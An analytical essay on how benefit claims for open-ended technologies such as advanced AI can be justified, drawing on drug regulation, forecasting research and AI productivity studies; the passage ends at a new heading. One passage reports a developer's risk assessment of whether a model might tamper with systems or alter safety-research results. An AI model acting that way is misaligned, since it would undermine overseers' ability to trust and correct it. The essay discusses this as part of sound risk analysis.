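# Justifying predictions of benefit for technologies whose capabilities cannot be specified in advance

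## Why the usual ways of showing benefit do not apply

A benefit claim states that a technology will do more good than harm for specified people, compared with a specified alternative. Companies, laboratories and governments make such claims when they want money, permission or public trust, and for most products they can support the claims with tests. These tests rely on a specification, which is a written account of what the product is for and what it must and must not do. An open-ended technology has no full specification because nobody can list its capabilities before someone builds it. Its capabilities are what it can do under given conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Advanced artificial intelligence is the main current example. Basic physics research and nanotechnology raised the same difficulty earlier.

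The boundary between experimental and established technologies is blurred. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) draws it according to how much experience people have with a technology. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental, but Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was. Nuclear power falls on both sides, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

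People who expect an open-ended technology to do good offer substitutes for the missing tests. They make forecasts, cite past inventions, build numerical models or write scenarios. They also promise to release the technology in steps, control its goals or limit its scope, or they ask the public to trust the developer. To judge these substitutes, we need to understand the tests they replace, which are most developed in drug approval.

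### A drug with a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may approve a drug only if it is safe and effective under the conditions of use in its labelling. Since every drug has adverse effects, "safe" here means the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out how the agency makes that judgement, and most of the steps require something to be written down beforehand.

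The applicant first states a medical use and an intended population, since it cannot recruit for a trial without them. It then chooses a comparison, which may be a placebo, another dose, no treatment, an existing drug or the record of earlier patients. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, explains that the comparison separates the drug's effect from the effects of the disease's natural course, patients' expectations and observer bias. Next, the applicant chooses an endpoint, a precisely defined measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. The applicant has to specify all of these in advance. Harms are a partial exception, since doctors who watch patients closely can record an injury that nobody predicted, though only in the sort of people who joined the trial and took the drug as directed.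 The last step is a judgement that depends on all the earlier ones. The FDA tolerates more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when healthy people take a preventive medicine.

Lecanemab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease, shows how much the assessment of a drug depends on its stated use. The European Medicines Agency, EMA (2024), describes a trial presented by the company Eisai, in which 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either the drug or a placebo. After 18 months, their scores on a dementia scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse, had risen by 1.21 points with the drug and 1.66 without it, a difference of 0.45 points. However, 12.6% of treated patients had fluid build-up in the brain and 16.9% had small bleeds, mostly without symptoms but in some cases serious. The agency refused the application in July 2024.

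Four months later the agency recommended approving the same drug on data from the same trial, after Eisai narrowed the claim to people with one copy or none of ApoE4, a gene linked to a higher risk of these side effects. This removed 274 patients from the analysis. Among the other 1,521, the drug's advantage was 0.53 of a point. Fluid build-up affected 8.9% of them, against 1.3% on placebo, and small bleeds affected 12.9%, against 6.8%. The agency required brain scans before treatment and before three of the later doses, and the European Commission eventually approved the drug with the restricted label, as pharmaphorum's *After delay, Alzheimer's drug Leqembi gets green light in EU* reported.

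Critics have disputed the claim. In 2026 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, judged the effect of this class of antibodies on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months to be "trivial". Healthed's *Cochrane finds Alzheimer’s drugs ineffective, as experts slam the review* reported the reply that the review pooled 17 studies of seven drugs, and that only two of those studies tested antibodies that US and Australian regulators currently approve. The dispute is therefore about which drugs belong in the same average. Evidence can help resolve it because the original claim specifies a drug, a group of patients, a scale and a length of time.

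### Taking the specification away

Regulators can test an AI product when it has a stated use. *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. A device that reads scans, for example, has a stated medical use, and regulators can test it against that use. The difficulty arises with general-purpose models, which are not limited to a stated use. *Certified Safe* urges serious consideration of an approval system for the most advanced AI models, but it calls for a good deal of groundwork before any agency applies approval rules to a general-purpose model.

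We may not know what the technology can do, what people will do with it, or, for AI, what goals it will pursue. These three unknowns are easy to confuse.

A technology's capabilities can surprise the people who build it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the general public, partly because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and the skill came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Testers at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model access to vulnerable networks and directed it to attack them. They found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks, whereas two years earlier the best models could barely finish beginners' exercises.

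In the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), one commentator doubts that the skill was a by-product. He or she suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and a scoring rule rewards success. The commentator had not seen the training process, and Anthropic's own account contradicts this hypothesis. If it is right, the example is weaker, because the capability would have surprised only outsiders, and a fuller account from Anthropic would have prevented the surprise.

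Knowing what a technology can do is not enough to predict how people will use it. Wireless is the standard example. According to *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015), experimenters first built the apparatus to measure electromagnetic waves in the laboratory. Others then used it to reach places that telegraph wires could not, such as lighthouses, and later to carry voices, first between two stations and then to the whole public. The experimenters knew that their device sent and detected waves, but they could not have learned about broadcasting from further laboratory measurements, because it depended on what other people wanted and were willing to pay for. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* likewise observes that people do not always use new tools at work as the engineers expected.

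Unlike drugs or radios, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps behaves as if it has goals, and these may differ from what its makers wanted. Researchers call the effort to make the two agree *alignment*. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether the model might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The company wrote that it did "not believe" the model had "dangerous coherent goals" of a kind that would raise this risk. This is a statement of belief, and a complete list of the model's skills would not settle whether it is correct, because the same skill at finding flaws can be used to repair them or to exploit them.

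Progress on one of these unknowns may not reduce the others. A laboratory could measure every capability of a model and still not know who would use it. If a model reliably did whatever its user asked, whether it did good or harm would still depend on the request.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and the control dilemma

The figures for lecanemab describe a risk in the strict sense, because the possible outcomes are known and their probabilities can be estimated. About one in eight treated patients had fluid build-up in the brain. A doctor can explain that risk to a patient, and an agency can weigh it. Under deep uncertainty, the possible outcomes or their probabilities are unknown or disputed. In *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, Pilditch (2024) traces this idea to the economist John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and adds that such uncertainty may be impossible to resolve for a given decision.

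*Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty, which helps explain why it may be hard to resolve. Study can reduce uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, but not uncertainty that comes from chance, as in a coin toss. The third kind comes from factors the forecaster left out altogether. In the paper's example, a team tries to foresee how deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) will affect an election and does not think to include social media. Even if the team estimates everything else carefully, it will miss the scenarios that matter most. More data will not help, because nobody collects data on a factor they have not thought of. The paper recommends bringing in people from other fields, which broadens the range of factors considered but may still leave out important ones.

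Medicine mostly avoids this problem because, as Van de Poel observes, the possible effects of a clinical experiment are usually known even when their probabilities are not. A new technology may affect a society in ways of kinds nobody has anticipated, and the effects may take a long time to appear. Doorn, Spruit and Robaey (2016), in *Editors’ Overview*, cite asbestos and the pesticide DDT, whose dangers were discovered late. They rightly deny that this is a reason to reject new technologies wholesale. Deep uncertainty applies to benefits too, as the history of wireless shows, so it weakens confident predictions of harm as much as of good.

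Waiting to see what a technology does and then correcting what goes wrong is harder than it sounds. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. In this control dilemma, people can still control a technology early on but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Control becomes harder because of what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which investment, habits and other systems grow up around a technology until changing it means changing them as well.

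Collingridge also described a trap that affects claims of benefit, the "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra capacity to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more energy. The planners then seem to have been right, even though their forecast helped to cause the rise in demand, and nobody finds out how a smaller or more efficient system would have done.

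### What more testing can and cannot do

Testing for longer before release can reduce early ignorance about what a technology can do. For example, people found Mythos Preview's dangerous skill while Anthropic could still limit who had access, and the company did so. More testing is worthwhile for capabilities that testers know to look for and can provoke in a laboratory.

It still has limits, and some of them appear even in drug testing, where conditions are best. MDedge reported from a study by Joseph Ross and colleagues that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Rare injuries and slow ones therefore tend to appear after approval, when many more people take the drug for much longer. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports the same study's finding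 that, of 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a later safety event over a median follow-up of almost twelve years. The 123 events were 61 new boxed warnings, 59 safety notices and three withdrawals.

Where the FDA lets a drug through early, on less complete evidence, later corrections are common. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found them for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, typically about two years after approval. (That count includes ordinary additions to the label's warnings, so the two rates are not comparable.)

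Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and a new warning dealt with most of the rest. These problems were easy to correct because each drug had a label to amend, doctors who prescribe it, and an agency with the power to act. A larger or longer trial would also have caught some of the harms sooner, because patients take doses in a trial just as they do in later use. Much of what people want to know about an open-ended technology cannot be tested this way. Whether it changes employment, elections or the balance between states depends on millions of people adopting it and responding to one another, which a laboratory cannot reproduce. Van de Poel concludes that the uncertainties often shrink only once the technology is in society, so he calls its introduction a social experiment.

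Capability tests also have a ceiling. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a set of security exercises, at the first attempt, so the benchmark could no longer measure the limits of its ability. A model can also be in heavy use before general release. When Anthropic wrote its risk report, the model was not open to the general public, but the company's own staff already used it heavily for coding and producing data, and some customers had access. People had begun to organize work around the model before its assessment was finished. Longer testing delays the point at which society starts to learn and provides some knowledge in the meantime, but it does not resolve the part of the dilemma that comes from learning only through use. Collingridge's own remedies start from that problem and rely on decisions that are easy to reverse.

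### Four questions for a benefit claim

The leading AI developers describe their purposes in terms far broader than any drug label. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. Google DeepMind's stated mission is to build AI responsibly "to benefit humanity", and Anthropic's refers to humanity's "long-term benefit". These are aims, which need no evidence, but they become claims of benefit when a company uses them to justify going ahead. It is then fair to ask, as a drug regulator would, who would benefit, compared with what, with what confidence, and what would show the claim to be wrong.

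A benefit to "all of humanity" can mean that each person gains, or that total gains exceed total losses even if some people lose. Lecanemab failed for one population but passed for a smaller group within it. When the FDA assesses opioid painkillers, it also counts harm to people who were never patients, such as those who misuse someone else's pills. Van de Poel points out that individual consent does not work as a safeguard for technologies whose risks fall on everybody at once, because it would give every affected person a veto.

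Predictions of benefit tend to leave out what the technology is being compared with. Genus and Stirling complain that European innovation policy counts the gross number of jobs a programme creates, when the useful figure is the difference between that number and the number the same money would have created elsewhere. With AGI, the alternative might be no AGI, AGI ten years later, AGI from a rival, or a collection of narrower systems. A claim of benefit can be true compared with one of these and false compared with another, so if a developer says only that AGI will be beneficial, the claim is too incomplete to be judged true or false.

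The FDA accepts more uncertainty about a drug when the disease is serious and untreated. This reasoning does not transfer easily to new technologies, because the patient who takes a doubtful drug has the disease, whereas the people who bear the uncertainty about a new technology may not have needed it. Who made the estimate also matters. Nanayakkara and colleagues suspect that researchers, whom institutions reward for useful discoveries, tend to expect good results from their own work. They did not measure this bias, but its likelihood is reason enough to ask for the evidence behind a stated confidence.

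Basic research often has no good answer to "to whom?" but may deserve support anyway, so a weak answer to one question does not defeat a claim. A weak answer to the last question is harder to excuse. Eisai's trial could have found no difference between drug and placebo, which would have clearly counted against the drug. "Long-term benefit" has no date or measure, so a developer could keep asserting it after almost any outcome. To make it testable, someone would have to say in advance which outcomes, by when, would count against it. They would also have to guard against the hedging circle, in which a technology spreads because people forecast its success and the spread is then taken as proof.

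## How well capabilities, uses and effects can be forecast

If developers could forecast what a new system will do, how people will use it and what effects will follow, they could answer a regulator's questions before building anything. The claim that nobody can do this for AI is partly empirical, and researchers have tested much of it. A forecast of benefit has to predict capabilities from inputs (mainly computing power and data), uses from capabilities, and effects from uses. Forecasters have done far better at some of these steps than at others.

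### From computing power to skills

The quantity that AI developers predict best is a language model's loss. They train the model to predict the next fragment of a text, and the loss is its average error. For each fragment, one takes the probability the model gave to what actually came next, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how the loss L falls as computing power C rises. A common form is

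L = E + A / C^α

Here E is the error that no amount of computing power removes, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small models. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the removable error by about 11%, and another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by about 11% again. A laboratory can train some small models, fit the curve and predict fairly accurately the loss of a much larger model.

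Developers can predict a larger model's loss, but they cannot predict its skills in the same way, because the loss is an average over an enormous amount of text. A skill that matters for one word in ten thousand can go from absent to perfect while the average barely moves. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, drew attention to this mixture of predictable loss and "unpredictable specific capabilities". The mixture is awkward for policy because the predictable fall in loss encourages developers to build larger models, even though the unpredictable capabilities make it hard to foresee what will happen once people use them.

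Researchers then argued about how real the surprises were. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tasks were scored. Suppose a test gives credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time passes about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per digit it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. The score appears to jump even though the underlying skill improves steadily.

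Schaeffer's point is sound, so forecasters using a finer measure could have anticipated some of the surprises. However, someone who needs all ten digits of an answer to be correct has little use for eight correct ones, so usefulness may jump even when skill improves gradually. Forecasters also have to know which skill to measure.

Forecasting of named skills has improved since then. The simplest method fits a straight line (after a suitable transformation) between loss and the score on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found a close fit in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on saved versions of openly available models and used it, instead of a fixed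 formula, to extrapolate their scores. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks that were not in its training data.

Given a test and a series of earlier scores, researchers can often predict roughly what the next model will score. This is strong evidence against the broad claim that AI capabilities are unpredictable. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports success with a simple formula based on training compute and the amount of text supplied with the question. The fit held for models spanning a thousandfold range of computing power. But an average error over 66 tasks can hide a large error on one of them, and the method only works for capabilities that someone has already thought to test.

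The forecasts also depend on how developers train the model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with equal loss have similar skills as long as the mix of training data stays the same, even when researchers vary the architecture at random. But the relationship between loss and skill differs greatly between tasks, and on some tasks models with lower loss score worse. After the main training run, developers also train the model further on instructions and worked tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research in which this later stage brings out latent skills and leaves models built with similar computing power far apart in performance. The size of a planned data centre is therefore a much weaker guide to a model's skills than the loss curve suggests.

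### Right about the trend, wrong about the date

Forecasters may foresee a capability and still misjudge when it will arrive. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of software task (in hours of work for a human expert) that it completes at a given success rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 predicted the longest time horizon at 80% success that any system would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records.

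On 8 May METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview of 3 hours and 6 minutes. About five-sixths of the rise that the experts expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks. Anthropic had announced the model in April, so part of the experts' error may have been to miss progress that had already happened but that METR had not yet measured. That hardly makes the forecast more useful, because a regulator who relied on it would have been just as unprepared.

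Mathematics gives a different kind of comparison, because mathematicians write down in advance what they would like to know. In 2026 an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Anyone could have put "settles the unit-distance conjecture" on a list of possible capabilities decades ago, so to that extent the premise that nobody can list capabilities in advance is too strong. But the list could not have included how the conjecture would be settled. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord said in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the disproof connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related, which gave mathematicians new ideas to import. Much of the value of the result lies in that connection, and a forecaster who had correctly predicted steady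 improvement in mathematics could not have named it.

### Forecasts over decades

Claims about what AI will do for humanity usually extend beyond the next model. Only a few studies have checked technology forecasts over periods that long, and their headline results range from 14% to 76% of forecasts correct.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred innovations that they thought very likely before 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed the list once that date had passed. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that eight experts rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and that a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 passed. The experts rated "pervasive business use of computers" well, and human hibernation and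 mining with nuclear explosives poorly.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reads this as extreme overconfidence. Kahn and Wiener's wording leaves some doubt about this reading, but they also printed a separate list of "less likely" innovations with odds of up to five to one in favour, so they must have been more confident than that about the main list.

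Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result. They took 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti work for the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that such forecasts are useful, but they state their rules clearly. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had fully tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally. They excluded statements too vague to score and removed caveats such as "if sufficient progress is made" from the rest.

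In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as correct only if both the event and its date were right. According to Kott and Perconti, the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, compared with only 14% of those that looked further ahead. The predicted dates were as likely to be too early as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates.

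Much of the difference between 14% and 76% probably comes from these rules. Kott and Perconti would count a weapon predicted for 2020 that arrived in 2005 as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure. The looser rule is sometimes the fair one for a claim of benefit, since a cure that comes early still provides the predicted benefit. The date matters more when the claim compares AGI now with AGI in ten years, or when governments need time to prepare.

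Forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than others in all three studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication came true, against fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributed this to steady trends in the power and cost of computers that were already visible in 1967. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy score of 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found computer and robotics forecasts more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why. These results are encouraging for anyone forecasting AI, but someone could correctly predict that every business would use computers without predicting whether the businesses would benefit.

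A worse problem for open-ended technologies is that these studies start from what forecasters wrote down, so they cannot count what forecasters left out. Kott and Perconti say this is perhaps a "far more profound limitation" of their work than the difficulty of interpreting old predictions. A set of forecasts could score 100% and still omit the most important invention of the period. Kott and Perconti also chose not to score whether a technology had spread or had much impact, because that depends on wars and budgets as well as engineering. Their score of 0.76 is therefore for predicting capabilities and does not support predictions about use or effects.

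It is also hard to know how impressive any of these scores are. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 scenarios for mental health care written in 1981. Its panel expected nine to happen and nine not to, and thirty years later 13 of these predictions (72%) had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the panel probably had some skill, but less than one might infer from the 72%. Most of the other studies have no such baseline. Muehlhauser complains about this in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), and also that forecasters seldom state how confident they are. To improve matters, Open Philanthropy funded a larger study, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which set out to check at least 400 forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results difficult to learn from too.

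### What programmers did with the tools

Software is the best field for studying how capabilities turn into effects, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record almost everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double output within twelve months. The measure was pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

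Output per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The chief's target was therefore about right, although it took ten months to reach and very little changed at the time of the announcement. To find out how much of the rise was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had not changed. By this method, output rose by around 12% at first and then grew with use, to a total gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods estimated that output rose on average by only about 14% and 18% at adoption, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Even so, researchers with complete logs and two years of hindsight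 cannot determine the size of the effect, so we should doubt precise forecasts of it.

The same tools also affected people very differently. The heaviest quarter of users produced about three times as much as before, average users produced 5 to 26% more, and light users produced no more. (Productive people may use AI more, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.) In code repositories created since 2022 the gain was 44%, but in older ones it was 12%, which could have been chance. Gains were similar for junior and senior engineers in the study by He and colleagues. But a study in *Science* of about 160,000 programmers, summarised in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that less experienced programmers used AI most while experienced ones got the benefit. Earlier experiments cited by He and colleagues had found effects ranging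 from a 56% speed-up on isolated tasks to a 19% slowdown among experienced open-source developers. A forecaster who knew what the tool could do would still not have known which of these effects to expect.

More pull requests do not necessarily lead to more software or better software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to the finished product. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer observed in the same week one year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table gives the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

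| Measure of output | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the later stages, where people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other, and at zero they would be useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. If the two are given equal weight for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 means that doubling the AI's output with human effort unchanged raises the combined output by 21%, and increasing it without limit raises the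 combined output by only 26%.

The extra software did not attract extra users either. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which explanation is right. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits might be larger. Still, a forecast that inferred benefit directly from lines of code would have been wrong by more than a factor of ten, and dollar estimates based on gains on single tasks risk the same kind of error.

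### Who sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this reasoning to society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform the economy, but they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, though new drugs will still have to go through clinical trials that take years. Rather than conclude from this that AI will change little, as many people do, they think it is more useful to ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them worse.

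If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can forecast AI's benefits by studying AI alone, because the benefits depend on decisions that institutions have not yet made. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they regard as both transformative and "normal".

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI would overcome such obstacles. The programmer studies give some support to both views. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. This is the kind of human bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues have in mind. The company responded largely by handing reviews to AI. Automated review went from 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many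 of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The rate at which developers later reversed changes stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but it would not reveal a slow loss of understanding of the code. The company overcame the bottleneck within months because its managers were willing to reduce human checking, which a hospital or drug regulator might not accept.

Kapoor and colleagues add that AI has advanced fastest on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a "growing chasm" between these and open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Their essay announces a new organisation for studying bottlenecks, so they have a stake in bottlenecks being important, but the warning about forecasts is sound. Scores on checkable tasks are the easiest to extrapolate, but they may be a poor guide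 to how well AI will perform in the management, care and judgement that many promised benefits depend on.

Ord also argues that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre would lack experience. It would be like a brilliant graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. Ord estimates that it would need a further six months to 20 years, depending on the job, before it could do senior work. Pooling experience across many copies could shorten this delay. The range is one thoughtful person's guess, and is probably most informative as a sign of how uncertain the delay is.

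### Asking a panel

Without a method for forecasting effects, one can ask many informed people. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In its spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected AGI by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Ord's own median for "transformative AI", which he defines partly by a doubling in the pace of science, is 2038. His date is hard to compare with the survey's because they refer to different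 events.

Answers to the AGI question are also forecasts of the panel's future opinion, which readers can easily mistake for forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report from the same project after critics pointed out that it had presented a question of this kind incorrectly.

To forecast effects, the panel used a scale that ranks technologies by their impact on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among people who answered twice, nine months apart, the experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose modestly from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But the scale measures only the size of an impact, so a technology could reach level 9 by doing enormous harm.

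In the survey, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over 20 years. More than four in ten experts therefore did not predict a benefit, even for a single rich country. Experts' answers also varied with the kind of effect: 72.7% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, but 68.4% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. To reach an overall verdict, someone has to decide how to weigh these effects against each other, and expertise in AI does not help with that.

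We also have no record of how well such panels forecast the effects of AI over decades. People disagree even about what present evidence means. Introducing a small survey it ran with the institute, METR (2025) wrote that "significant disagreement remains" over what measurements of AI's research skills imply. Some people expect an economic transformation if AI automates AI research, and others are sceptical.

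### Multiplying the steps

A claim of benefit depends on several forecasts all being right. Suppose it depends on a developer obtaining the planned computing power and data, the resulting model having a certain capability, people using it for a certain purpose, and that use having the stated effect. If each of these forecasts has a 70% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so at least one is probably wrong even though each is more likely than not to be right.

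The steps may well depend on one another. A model that turns out as capable as its developer hoped is likely to attract more of the expected users, and a forecaster who understands the trend in computing may be right about several steps for the same reason. If the first of four forecasts has a 70% chance of being right, and each later one has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have proved right, the chance that all four are right is 51%. If the four are always right or wrong together, it is 70%.

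Dependence can also lower the chance that all four steps happen. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview partly because of its hacking skill, so in that case more capability meant less use. If each step has a 30% chance of failing, it is possible that at least one always fails, because the four chances add up to more than 100%. From the individual figures alone, the chance that all four happen could therefore be anywhere from zero to 70%. To narrow that range, a forecaster has to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and justify each estimate.

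The 24% is the chance that the technology does good by the route described, so a low figure doesn't prove that the technology will disappoint. People could benefit from wireless without anyone having forecast broadcasting. However, harms can also arrive by unplanned routes.

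## Arguing from the record of past technologies

Supporters of new technologies often generalise from cases like wireless, which did good that its first makers had not foreseen. They concede that nobody can say what the next technology will do, and they rely on the record instead. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past technologies, taken together, have done more good than harm.
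2. This holds even for technologies that grew out of research whose results nobody could foresee.
3. The next technology resembles the past ones in the ways that matter.
4. Therefore the next technology will probably do more good than harm.

People who argue this way usually defend the first two premises and leave the third unstated. They also infer from the total benefit of past technologies that a single new one will be beneficial. An investment fund can make money over thirty years even if most of its shares lose money, because a few do extremely well. The record is therefore a better guide for someone who funds many research projects, such as a government, than for someone deciding whether to build one particular technology.

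### Bush and scientific capital

The best-known argument for funding research in bulk comes from Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told President Truman that new products and industries depend on new principles, which come from basic research, done without a practical use in view. He called such research "scientific capital" and wrote that industry and government laboratories mostly draw on it, while universities and a few research institutes add to it. Between 1930 and 1940, industry and government raised their research spending from $140 million to $309 million, but universities raised theirs only from $20 million to $31 million. Bush wanted public money to strengthen university research, and in 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF), though with a narrower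 role than he had proposed.

In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, Vannevar Bush drew his evidence from the recent past. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and American life expectancy had risen from 49 to 65 in forty years. He also observed that many important discoveries came from experiments "undertaken with very different purposes in mind". If he was right, basic research can be worth funding even when nobody can specify its results in advance. A government that cannot tell which projects will prove useful should fund many and let scientists choose their own subjects.

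Bush's examples are all successes, and he did not count the research that led nowhere. He said that science helps only "as a member of a team", so the fall in deaths cannot be credited to science alone. He also counted better weapons as a benefit, which they were for the United States. He dated his covering letter 5 July 1945. Eleven days later the United States tested the first atomic bomb, which basic physics had made possible, and people still disagree about whether to count it as a benefit or a harm.

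### The return on a year of research

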